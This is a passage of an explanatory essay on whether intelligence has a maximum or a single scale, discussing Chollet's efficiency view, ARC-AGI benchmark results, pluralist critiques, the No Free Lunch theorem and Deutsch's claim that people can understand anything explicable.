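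Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet thinks intelligence has to be measured on a particular set of tasks, and he recommends the tasks that matter to humans. He relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that all methods of solving problems do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A learner can do better than chance only if its assumptions suit the problems it meets. Human assumptions suit some problems much better than others. For example, people find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

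### Where a maximum would come from

The two-program example also suggests why efficiency might have a limit. If a solution contains 1,000 bits of information and a learner starts with 200 of them, the other 800 must come from its experience. Program A wasted nothing, so no learner could reach the same solution with a much smaller total of priors and experience. AIXI's method of prediction is the usual theoretical ideal of a learner that wastes nothing.

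This argument does not show how close people are to the limit. In 2019 Chollet wrote that there was no reason to assume in advance that human efficiency was an upper bound, and that researchers might build systems that generalise better than people do. But in a more recent post, which Towell quotes and criticises in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," not an unbounded quantity like height. Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where improvements become marginal once the ball is nearly a sphere. According to Towell, Chollet also holds that human intelligence is already close to the optimum.

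Nobody has measured how close people are to the optimum. Measuring it would require finding the length of the shortest solution to each task, which no program can calculate in general, and quantifying what people know at birth, which Chollet considers impractical. Towell adds that any optimum is relative to a set of problems, so people could be near it for the problems their ancestors faced and far from it for others. Chollet's earlier paper supports this with the example of finding the longest route.

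Whether intelligence has a maximum depends on which ratio a definition uses. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) defines it as the logarithm of the number of a system's independent outputs divided by the length of the system's description. If a fixed program gives correct outputs for an unlimited range of inputs, this ratio grows without limit.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the input grid in each pair into the output grid. In one task, the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker then receives a new input and builds the output from scratch, including its size. An answer counts only if every square is right. The tasks use no language or learned symbols.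 They assume only knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with, such as basic counting and geometry and the ideas that objects persist and that agents have goals.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but required test-takers to combine familiar concepts in new ways, as The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* explains. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the grids with 135 turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal.

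ARC-AGI-3's scoring comes closer to Chollet's definition because it depends on how many actions a player needs. The score for each level is the square of the ratio of human actions to AI actions. In an example from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, an AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1 per cent. An AI earns no bonus for using fewer actions than the person.

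AI scores rose very quickly in 2026. The table combines the model scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, which run to 20 November, with figures from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Test | What is new | People | Best AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Finding a rule from a few examples | About 85% on average | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Combining several concepts | Untrained people can solve every task | 95.8% |
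| ARC-AGI-3 | Discovering the rules and goal of a game | People can solve every game | 100%, or 81.2% in the standard set-up |

The human average for ARC-AGI-1 is uncertain. It comes from paid online workers, and *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast* reports that the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted they represent the average person.

The two AI scores for ARC-AGI-3 come from different harnesses, the programs that connect models to the game. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard harness and 100 per cent with the other. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness. Every leading model had scored below 1 per cent when the test launched eight months earlier.

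High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are expensive. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's analysis of an earlier model, reports that the model's best standard run scored 62.7 per cent and cost $26,098 for the whole test. A run with the other harness scored 99.9 per cent and cost $18,817. Human participants received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each game they finished. The energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game at ordinary electricity prices.

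Cheaper systems have also improved on ARC-AGI-2. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent at about $0.20 a task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent with open-source AI and no internet access.

In April 2026, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said that rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. After the gains came, ARC Prize called them a step change but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its next test, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas.

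### Training, evolution and memory

These results weaken the case that people are near the maximum. Towell counted the human lead on ARC among the evidence for Chollet's claim, and that lead has disappeared. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure. If the number of actions is a good measure of learning efficiency, a typical person is well short of the maximum.

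Chollet could reply that Astra's developers had already trained it on an enormous amount of data, some of which may have prepared it for such puzzles. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes laboratories tuning their systems to the logic of the earlier tests. In Chollet's formula, anything useful that a system learned before the task counts as priors and lowers its score. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions within the game, so the result does not show that Astra learns twice as efficiently as a person. For the same reason, the earlier human lead in accuracy did not measure how much more efficient people were.

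Evolution shaped the human brain over a vast number of lives. Chollet counts the resulting innate knowledge as priors, but not the process that produced it. He argues that people inherit little such knowledge because evolution passes information into genes very slowly. Applied consistently to models, this rule would count only the useful knowledge a model has when it starts a task, however much data it took to produce.

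However, people inherit a way of learning as well as knowledge. Chollet does not count the way of learning as a prior, because it is the intelligence he wants to measure. A language model acquires at least some of its way of learning during training, so a fair comparison would have to exempt that part of its training too, but nobody knows how to separate it from the rest. Chollet acknowledges that the boundary between knowledge and a way of learning is subjective, because knowledge helps a system acquire skills.

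The practical solution is to test systems on tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen. This exposes skill that comes from preparation for particular tasks. In tests with Duke University, the model Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with the help of a hand-designed harness, but 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. General knowledge can still affect results on unseen tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* concluded that the reasoning of AI systems was still tied to the knowledge their training had covered.

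Some systems do reasonably well with little knowledge. Faisal reports that a small model trained from scratch scored 35.69 per cent on the competition's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that uses a few built-in ideas about objects and shapes. It scored 13.33 per cent on the public tasks, at $0.000035 per task. The leading models, which have much more knowledge and computing power, score far higher, and the tests do not show how much each advantage contributes to the difference.

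Memory is also hard to separate from efficiency. Towell reports that Chollet treats memory as an advantage distinct from the conversion ratio. Yet the change of harness, which mainly affected what Astra could remember between moves, raised its score by about 30 points. ARC Prize now reports both scores, using the standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the other to measure how well each performs with the tools its maker provides.

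### Whether a limit on efficiency limits ability

Even if people learn about as efficiently as anything could, machines might still become far more capable. A limit on efficiency restricts how much skill a system gets from each unit of information, but not how much information it gets. Suppose a machine learned no more efficiently than a person but ran 100 times as fast, in 1,000 copies that shared everything they learned. It would gain 100,000 years of experience in one year, although much of that would be repetitive. It could also keep all its knowledge, while each person has to start again. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay on how far better algorithms could improve AI, lists other things that developers could still increase, including model size, memory and computing power.

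The ratio also leaves out the time and computation that learning takes. A system could extract everything useful from its data and still need centuries to do so. Chollet recognises this and suggests that other definitions could include efficiency in computation, time, energy or risk. Improving any of these could matter a great deal in practice, even if information efficiency had reached its maximum.

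In Towell's account, Chollet answers that people can mostly get the advantages of machines from external tools, such as speed from a calculator and memory from a notebook. Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables but does not let anyone consider them all together, because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. His example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on the interactions of all its parts at once, and people with supercomputers had failed for decades to predict it.

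AlphaFold is a tool that people built and now use, so in one sense it supports Chollet. But it trained on a large collection of known protein structures, so it can far exceed people at its task without learning more efficiently than they do. If developers could repeat this across most tasks, the limit that Chollet describes would not prevent superintelligence.

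## The view that abilities differ in kind and have no single order

AlphaFold predicts protein structures far better than people can, but it can do nothing else. Whether it is more intelligent than a person depends on how much that task should count, and many thinkers hold that no fact about the world determines this. They think there are many separate abilities and no single scale that ranks every system.

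The technology writer Kevin Kelly compared the usual picture of intelligence to a ladder, with small animals on the low rungs and geniuses near the top. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he challenged readers to rank eight animals, including a squirrel, an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, from least to most intelligent. Nobody has evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but its other abilities are much weaker than ours. Kelly also argues that bacteria are as highly evolved as people, because every living species has three billion years of successful reproduction behind it. That argument is less convincing, because a lineage can last as long as ours without becoming intelligent. The ranking challenge is harder to answer, but some pairs of animals may still have a clear order.

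*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives the most careful version of the argument. It rejects the "linear model", on which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on one scale. In this model, AI starts as "narrow" systems that do a few tasks well, reaches AGI at about the human level, and goes on to superintelligence. The model is about order, not speed, so someone who expects intelligence to grow exponentially also relies on it, because a growth curve needs a quantity on its vertical axis.

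Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that intelligence exists and define it as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. They call an intelligence more general if it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They disagree with Legg and Hutter about combining performance across them into a single score, because they see no principled way to sort the many possible goals and environments into types and give each type a weight. Leike and Hutter's proof that changing the reference machine can reverse a ranking supports this objection, because the reference machine determines the weights in Legg and Hutter's measure.

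### Human level as a standard

The linear model uses people as its main reference point, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to this on three grounds. The standard shifts, because people stop treating an achievement as a sign of intelligence once a machine has managed it, as happened with chess. It is vague, because nobody knows how to weigh a machine's strengths against its weaknesses. It is also arguably unprincipled, because apes presumably have general intelligence too, yet nobody proposes an "ape level". People cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, but judging their intelligence by such feats would be as unfair as judging a self-driving car's intelligence by how well it plays chess.

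Vagueness is the serious problem, but the other two complaints have fair answers. People may have had good reason to change their minds about chess, because they had assumed that playing it well required broader abilities and Deep Blue showed that it didn't. Using people as the standard is reasonable for finding out whether machines can do people's jobs, as long as nobody mistakes the human level for a natural boundary.

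Suppose that three systems and a person take tests of three abilities, each marked out of ten.

| | First ability | Second ability | Third ability | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 1:1:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 26 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 39 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 54 |
| Person | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 36 |

A scores higher than B when all the abilities have equal weight, but B scores well above A when the third ability counts four times as much as each of the others. The order changes when the third ability's weight passes 11/6, or about 1.8, and nothing about A or B makes a weight of 1 more correct than a weight of 2. A is also above the human level with equal weights and below it with the other weightings, so two testers who agree about every score can disagree about whether A has reached the human level.

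Unless the abilities share a unit, equal weights are no more neutral than any others, because their effect depends on the scale used to mark each test. If a tester marks the third ability out of 40 instead of 10, A's 2 becomes 8 and B's 8 becomes 32. Adding the marks with equal weights then gives A 26 and B 39, the same totals as in the last column.

In practice, the choice of weights can change which model ranks first. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined a public leaderboard that averaged six tests for 4,576 language models. When they weighted the tests at random, the top model changed 38 per cent of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics test.

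Systems can be compared without weighting the tests by ranking one above another if it does better on most of them, but these rankings can form a circle. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared the accuracy, speed and brevity of three older models answering questions in formal logic. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Gordienko and colleagues found circles of this kind in 51 of the 57 subjects they searched.

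The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three candidates and two voters, no voting rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a coherent overall ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The overall ranking must place X above Y if every voter does, its order of X and Y must depend only on how the voters rank those two, and no single voter may always determine the result. But a rule that fails for some sets of rankings may still work for those that occur in practice. Gordienko and colleagues identify patterns that guarantee a coherent result by majority vote. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested, one of these patterns held in every subject.

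### Dominance and superintelligence

C ranks above A and B for any positive weights. With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, C leads A by 7w₃ and B by 6w₁ + 5w₂ + w₃, both of which are positive. C dominates the other two systems because it is at least as good as each of them on every ability and better on at least one. Dominance gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others, such as A and B, unranked.

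Dominance is also the only kind of superiority that holds under every choice of weights. If one system is better than another at even a single ability, a tester can rank it higher by giving that ability enough weight. Dominance requires no common unit either, because it depends only on which system does better at each ability, not on the size of the difference.

Superintelligence therefore does not need a single scale. Good's 1965 definition describes a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which means it is better than people at every ability by a wide margin. This makes sense without the linear model, although Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote it as part of the linear tradition. Nick Bostrom's definition, which they also quote, requires only that an intellect greatly exceed people in "virtually all domains of interest". This allows exceptions,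 so some weighting of abilities will still put people first, though it may have to be extreme. For example, if a machine beats people by four points at 99 abilities and loses by four points at one, people come out ahead only if that one ability counts for more than the other 99 together.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that such a machine is unlikely. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities alongside odd weaknesses, and they think people will probably keep some advantages as long as our architecture differs from AI's. This forecast does not follow from the problem of weights. The human lead on ARC-AGI-3 disappeared within eight months, so a current weakness is also poor evidence of a lasting one.

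They agree with the philosopher Susan Schneider that AI need not pass through a humanlike stage on its way to superintelligence. In the table, a system could develop from A into C without ever resembling the person who scores 6 on everything. Schneider warns that people who expect a humanlike machine to come first could be caught off guard.

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe a more radical pluralist position, that different creatures do not even face the same problems. Desert ants find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. This works well in a featureless desert but would be disastrous in a forest, where landmarks matter more. A realist, who believes in one universal capacity, replies that ants and people both solve the problem of planning a path,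 by different methods. The pluralist answers that "planning a path" is an outsider's description, and that the ant has no such problem. If the pluralist is right, even dominance is undermined, because there is no shared list of abilities on which anything could dominate anything else.

For most questions about AI, however, the outsider's description is enough. Someone who wants to know whether a machine can design a drug can set that task and look at the result, whatever problem the machine is "really" solving. Oldenburg and colleagues also point out a problem with the radical position. If every strategy that suits its niche counts as intelligent, so does every species that has survived, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists would do better to study other properties, such as how dangerous one agent is to others.

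### Specialists and generalists

Kelly argues against a machine like C on the engineering principle that a designer cannot optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outdo any person's physical feats, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Kelly predicts the same for AI.

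A superintelligence would only have to beat people, though, not the best specialist in every field. Trade-offs also apply most strictly when resources are fixed, and a system with far more memory and computing power could improve at everything at once. Finally, one system can contain several specialists. If a program sends each task to whichever of A and B does it better, the combination scores 9, 9 and 8, which dominates both. The program would have to recognise each kind of task, but that is much easier than being good at all of them.

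Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people are specialists too. Evolution fitted us for the tasks that survival required, such as walking and seeing, which feel easy to us but are hard for computers. Chess feels hard to us, although computers find good moves easily. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, yet Goldfeder and colleagues deny that he is good at chess in any objective sense, because it is not especially difficult to write a program that plays far better. Yann LeCun, a co-author and pioneer of neural networks, makes the same point in an interview, LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), where he notes that a $30 gadget can beat us at chess.

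According to Goldfeder and colleagues, people seem general to themselves only because they cannot perceive their blind spots. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that a brain could in principle learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little time, memory or attention. The chess example shows that the best human performance may be far from the best possible one. It is weaker evidence that people are narrow, because Carlsen was not born with a talent that evolution had shaped for chess, and people who cannot play well have built machines that can.

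Goldfeder and colleagues criticize generality and want researchers to replace AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that could learn to exceed people at any task people can do and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. Unlike Good's machine, it would not have to master every human task at once, but it could still learn everything people can and more. LeCun also says there is "no question" that machines will one day match people in all domains.

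Goldfeder and colleagues' measure still requires someone to decide how much each task counts, because one system may learn languages faster while another learns games faster. They limit the tasks to useful ones but leave open what makes a task useful.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from the No Free Lunch theorem, on which Chollet relied, that no system can be truly general. A small case is enough to prove the basic idea. Three objects are each labeled yes or no. A learner sees the first two labels and has to guess the third.

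There are eight ways to label three objects. They fall into four pairs, and within each pair the first two labels are the same and only the third differs:

| Labels the learner sees | Possible third labels | Correct guesses per pair |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | yes or no | 1 of 2 |
| yes, no | yes or no | 1 of 2 |
| no, yes | yes or no | 1 of 2 |
| no, no | yes or no | 1 of 2 |

The learner has the same evidence in both labellings of a pair, so it makes the same guess in both and is right in exactly one. Over all eight labellings it is right four times. A learner that copies the majority scores 50 per cent, as does one that always guesses against it, and one that tosses a coin averages 50 per cent. The same argument holds with more objects, because each unseen label is yes in half of the labellings that fit the evidence. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem,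 Kolmogorov Complexity*, credit the general result to David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer.

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learner beats the others on average when every labelling counts equally. But *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that counting every labelling equally amounts to assuming that what the learner has seen carries no information about what it hasn't. Under that assumption, a coin that had landed heads a thousand times in a row would be as likely to land tails as heads on the next toss.

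The result changes if some labellings are more likely than others. Suppose that the two labellings in which all three objects match are each three times as likely as any of the other six. The total weight is 3 + 3 + 6 = 12. The learner that copies the majority is right with a weight of 3 when it sees two yeses, 3 when it sees two noes, and 1 in each of the two mixed cases, which makes 8 out of 12, or 67 per cent. The perverse learner gets 4 out of 12, or 33 per cent, so in this world it is the worse of the two.

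The real world has a great deal of structure. Nearly all the data sets that the theorem averages over are incompressible, but Goldblum and colleagues found that real ones compress well. They also turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and trained neural networks designed for pictures on them. The networks learned rules that held for new cases. General-purpose networks have also replaced many specialised methods in language and vision.

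In a structured world, learners can be roughly ordered by how general they are. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, illustrates this with ways of predicting coin tosses. One rule always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. Laplace's rule of succession adds one to the number of heads so far and divides by the number of tosses plus two, so after four heads and no tails it gives heads a 5/6 chance. If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the fixed rule is better at first, but Laplace's rule catches up within a couple of hundred tosses. Laplace's rule also adapts to coins with any other bias. A person is more general still, because a person can also learn patterns in the sequence. If it keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads every time,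 while a person soon predicts each toss almost with certainty.

Laplace's rule does not strictly dominate the fixed rule, since it does worse in the early rounds with one particular coin. But it is never much worse and is often far better. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, without relying on the theorem, that a system with finite energy cannot do infinitely many tasks well. That is true, but nobody needs a machine to do infinitely many tasks, and learning one task can help with another when they share structure.

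### Whether a rough measure is enough

The most common reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that a measure can be rough and still useful. Scott Alexander's blog post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) compares intelligence with strength. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, since he would win any contest of lifting, gripping or fighting. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger, because one might punch better and the other lift more. "Strength" is still a useful word because people who are strong in one way tend to be strong in others, and Alexander accepts that it would be worthless if they were not. On this view, Einstein can be called more intelligent than a toddler without being ranked against Beethoven.

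The comparisons with a grandmother and a toddler need no scale, because one side is better at almost everything. A rough measure is more useful when each system is better at some things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each AI model a single number and finds that it predicts the model's test scores well, even though one model may be better at coding and another at interpreting images. Sometimes only part of a ranking is stable. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which scores how far language models change their manner of writing when prompted, combined its measures in several ways. The same four models came top and the same two came last each time, but the order of the top three depended on the weights.

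Critics can accept all this and still deny that the measure will carry over to new kinds of machine, because a correlation found in one population may not hold in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that IQ puzzles may go with wider abilities in people, but language models already score above the human average on such puzzles, and nobody concludes from this alone that they have those wider abilities. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* adds that AI models consist of several distinct functions, so discussions of them have to break "intelligence" into parts. The essay *General intelligence* partly answers these objections by arguing that the debate about AI concerns whatever separates people from chimpanzees, not the differences among people. The question then becomes whether a similar gap could open between people and machines.

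Chilson and Schwitzgebel use this view to caution both enthusiasts and sceptics about AI against generalising from one kind of test. Image-recognition programs can mistake a picture for something absurd after changes that no person would notice. On a linear model, a program that takes a strawberry for a toy poodle must be far less intelligent than we are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead treat the mistake as a blind spot, like those that optical illusions reveal in people. They consider it weak evidence of low ability elsewhere, just as a brilliant result on one kind of test is weak evidence of brilliance on others.

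Even a reliable ranking of intelligence would not show how far apart the ranks are. The newsletter Notes from the Circus compares intelligence scores with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which of them scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. Geologists know this because they have other ways to measure hardness. Some single abilities, such as speed of calculation, can be measured in equal steps, so a machine's lead over people has a definite size, but no such measure exists for intelligence as a whole.

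## The view that people can already understand anything explicable

The lack of a single scale for intelligence would matter less if all minds that can explain things could explain the same things. The physicist David Deutsch argues that they can in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He accepts that a machine could be faster than people and remember more, but denies that any machine or alien could grasp an idea that people could not, however much time and help they had.

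Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in treating knowledge as a set of explanations, which people guess and then try to refute. A good explanation is hard to change without spoiling it, as Barnum (2012) notes in a review of Deutsch's book. Deutsch's example is the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. A storyteller could replace the grief with anger, or Demeter with another god, and the myth would account for winter just as well. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, has no parts that can be replaced so easily. It also implies that Australia has summer during the European winter, which the myth does not. According to Barnum, Deutsch argues that every regularity in nature has an explanation, so people who fail to solve a problem lack only the necessary knowledge.

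### From universal computers to universal explainers

Deutsch's argument begins with hardware. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he describes brains as Turing-complete, or computationally universal. The brain's only hardware limits are therefore its speed and memory.

The next premise is that the program the human brain runs can create explanations, which Deutsch considers the same kind of activity as making up a story around a campfire. He also holds that this ability comes all at once. According to The Deep Dish's *Book Review*, his view is that a mind either can create explanatory knowledge or cannot, and one that can has no limit on what it can explain. Deutsch calls such a change a jump to universality, and his book gives examples from other fields. Roman numerals stop at M, for 1,000, so writing a very large number requires inventing new symbols or repeating M thousands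 of times. Ten digits are enough to write any whole number, because a digit's value depends on its position. An alphabet can likewise spell words that nobody has coined yet, whereas a system with one sign per word needs a new sign for each new word.

Technology can then make up the remaining differences. If engineers built a computer that thought faster than a brain, people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Deutsch extends this to specialised parts of the brain. If somebody were born without the part needed for love, or for mathematical insight, a device could replace it, because that part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, and the device could work out which signals to send. Deutsch concludes that people and AGI have the same range. By AGI he means a program that can do every type of thinking people can, including science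 and art, which is a stricter standard than matching a typical person on most tasks.

The hardware part of this argument does not set people apart from apes. Deutsch guesses that someone could put a fully human intellect into an ape's brain by making intricate changes to its neurons, since even people never use all their memory at once. On this view, apes mainly lack the program, so the conclusion about people rests on the claim that the human program lacks nothing that some other mind might have. Numerals and alphabets show that jumps to universality happen, but not that the ability to explain arrived in one. It is easy to prove that ten digits are enough to write every whole number, but nobody can give a similar proof for human thought because nobody knows how the program works.

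### Whether the ability comes all at once

Patel tested the all-or-nothing claim with the example of a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle, though it has never seen another cat do so. This looks like a guess followed by an experiment, which would be a small amount of creativity. Deutsch replied that genes can contain programs sophisticated enough to work in unfamiliar surroundings. A wolf chasing a rabbit has to avoid a pattern of trees it has never seen, and another wolf in its place would do the same. A dog stuck in a bush only shakes itself, because it has no concept of making matters worse temporarily to get out. Deutsch may be right, but his reply makes the claim hard to test, since he can attribute any clever act by an animal to an inherited program.

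Differences among people raise a similar difficulty. Patel pointed out that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, meaning they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing, and Deutsch said yes. Deutsch accepts that brain damage can prevent it, but he thinks that a deficit in a quarter of the population must come from what people have learned. Brett Hall, who has interviewed Deutsch, would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

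Patel then raised the IQs of identical twins who grow up in different families, which have a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might unconsciously respond to some unidentified trait that twins share. This answer is weak because he has no evidence of such a trait, but his position doesn't depend on it. People could differ from birth in how fast they learn and still all be able to learn the same things eventually. But some people might need longer than a human lifetime to learn some of those things.

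### Chimpanzees and quantum theory

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. According to Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, Deutsch considers this a step back towards belief in magic. In his book, he argues that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can help us as pencil and paper always have, and he quotes Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If no amount of computing could help, Deutsch argues, then the world is not explicable, and anyone who believes this might as well believe in gods.

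Here Deutsch moves too quickly from a limit on human understanding to a world without explanations. Rees does not deny that the hidden truths have an explanation, only that we can be sure of grasping it. Chimpanzees cannot understand atoms, but that does not make atoms supernatural. Deutsch can answer that we have the program for explaining and chimpanzees lack it, but this assumes that the ability to explain is all-or-nothing, which the comparison challenges.

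Deutsch is more convincing when he asks for reasons to believe that human understanding is limited. Mathematicians accept that almost all mathematical propositions are undecidable, but they accept it because of a proof, not because they think it arrogant to hope otherwise. Even a proven limit need not prevent understanding. If a law of physics contained a function whose values no computer could calculate, physicists could write it as f(x), study its properties and understand the law, although they could not make every prediction they wanted. Deutsch admitted to Patel that his view is a philosophical theory that no experiment could refute. He defends it by arguing that people could use an unexplained limit to dismiss any problem.

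The Scientific American columnist's reason is that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. The columnist adds that most physicists cannot make sense of quantum mechanics either, and use it because it works. But we learned calculus, though evolution did not prepare us for it. Rees himself marvels that brains suited to the African savannah can cope with the quantum world at all.

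### Simulating, understanding and discovering

Deutsch's conclusion combines three claims that need different support: that a person can simulate any computation, that they can understand any explanation, and that they can discover any explanation.

The claim about simulation is the most secure. With pencil, paper and a table of rules, a person can do whatever a Turing machine does, one step at a time, without knowing what the steps are for. Someone could confirm that each line of a long proof follows from earlier ones and still have no idea why the theorem is true. Rees, in *What are the limits of human understanding*, grants that any process is in principle computable, but denies that computing something is the same as having insight into it.

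Deutsch says in a September 2025 interview, Sana Labs' *David Deutsch*, that listeners have to guess what a speaker means, using words and behaviour as clues, and do not receive knowledge directly from the speaker. As a result, everyone has a slightly different version of their native language. If he is right, learning relativity from a textbook takes the same kind of ability as inventing it but less work, since a student with a good teacher can learn in a year what nobody knew before Einstein.

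With unlimited time, anyone who could recognise a good explanation could find one by writing out every possible text in order of length and stopping at the first that solved the problem. In practice this guarantees little. Texts of 60 bits are shorter than eight typed characters, but there are 2⁶⁰ of them. A person who examined one a second would need about 37 billion years to get through them, more than twice the age of the universe. A computer that examined 10¹⁵ a second would finish in about 19 minutes, even though it and the person are both universal.

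Each extra bit doubles the computer's work, so its speed helps only with short texts. Searching all 100-bit texts would take it about 40 million years. Any mind that makes discoveries therefore needs good guesses. If a person's hunches narrowed the 60-bit search to 1,000 candidates, the person would finish in 17 minutes, just ahead of the computer. Deutsch would presumably count such hunches as knowledge that anyone can acquire. But a mind that was better at forming them would have an advantage other than speed or memory, and he has not shown that such a mind is impossible.

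### Whether the person or the pair understands

Deutsch thinks that speed and memory are not real barriers to understanding because a person can use a fast computer too. Critics can object that the understanding then belongs to the person and the computer together.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results by one of its models, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. A computer had checked the proof, but the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that people seemed to have understood almost none of the new proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years but found the paper impossible to read without AI. When she asked the model Astra what one component of the proof achieved, it answered by combining claims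 from throughout the paper.

If mathematicians master this proof, they will understand something that a machine discovered, as Deutsch would expect. If they can only ever question a model about it, each mathematician will know parts of the proof, but only the mathematician and the model together will know why the conjecture is true.

Deutsch would probably reject the distinction. A mathematician's notes already contain steps that the mathematician cannot keep in mind, and nobody credits the notes with the understanding. His argument about replacement parts also implies that a device wired into the brain and sending the right signals would be as much a part of the person as the neurons are. This reply is good for such a device but weaker for a computer that someone consults through a screen. The reply also stretches the word "already". A person who absorbed a machine a million times larger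 than a brain might well understand new things, but an ape with Deutsch's intricate changes to its neurons would understand quantum theory, and few people would conclude that apes can already understand it. Deutsch can say that the ape needs a new program while the person needs only more speed and memory, but that assumes the human program is complete, which is the point in dispute.

Some explanations may be too long for one person to understand. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 50 years would cover about 2.2 billion words, so they could not finish a longer explanation unless it could be shortened. Deutsch's book gives a reason to hope that such explanations are rare. A simple account often exists at a higher level, which is why people can explain why a kettle boils without tracking a single molecule, but there is no guarantee that one always exists.

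Minds also do things other than understand. A programmer can understand exactly how a chess program works and still lose every game to it. Barnum suspects that Deutsch overrates explanation compared with other uses of reason.

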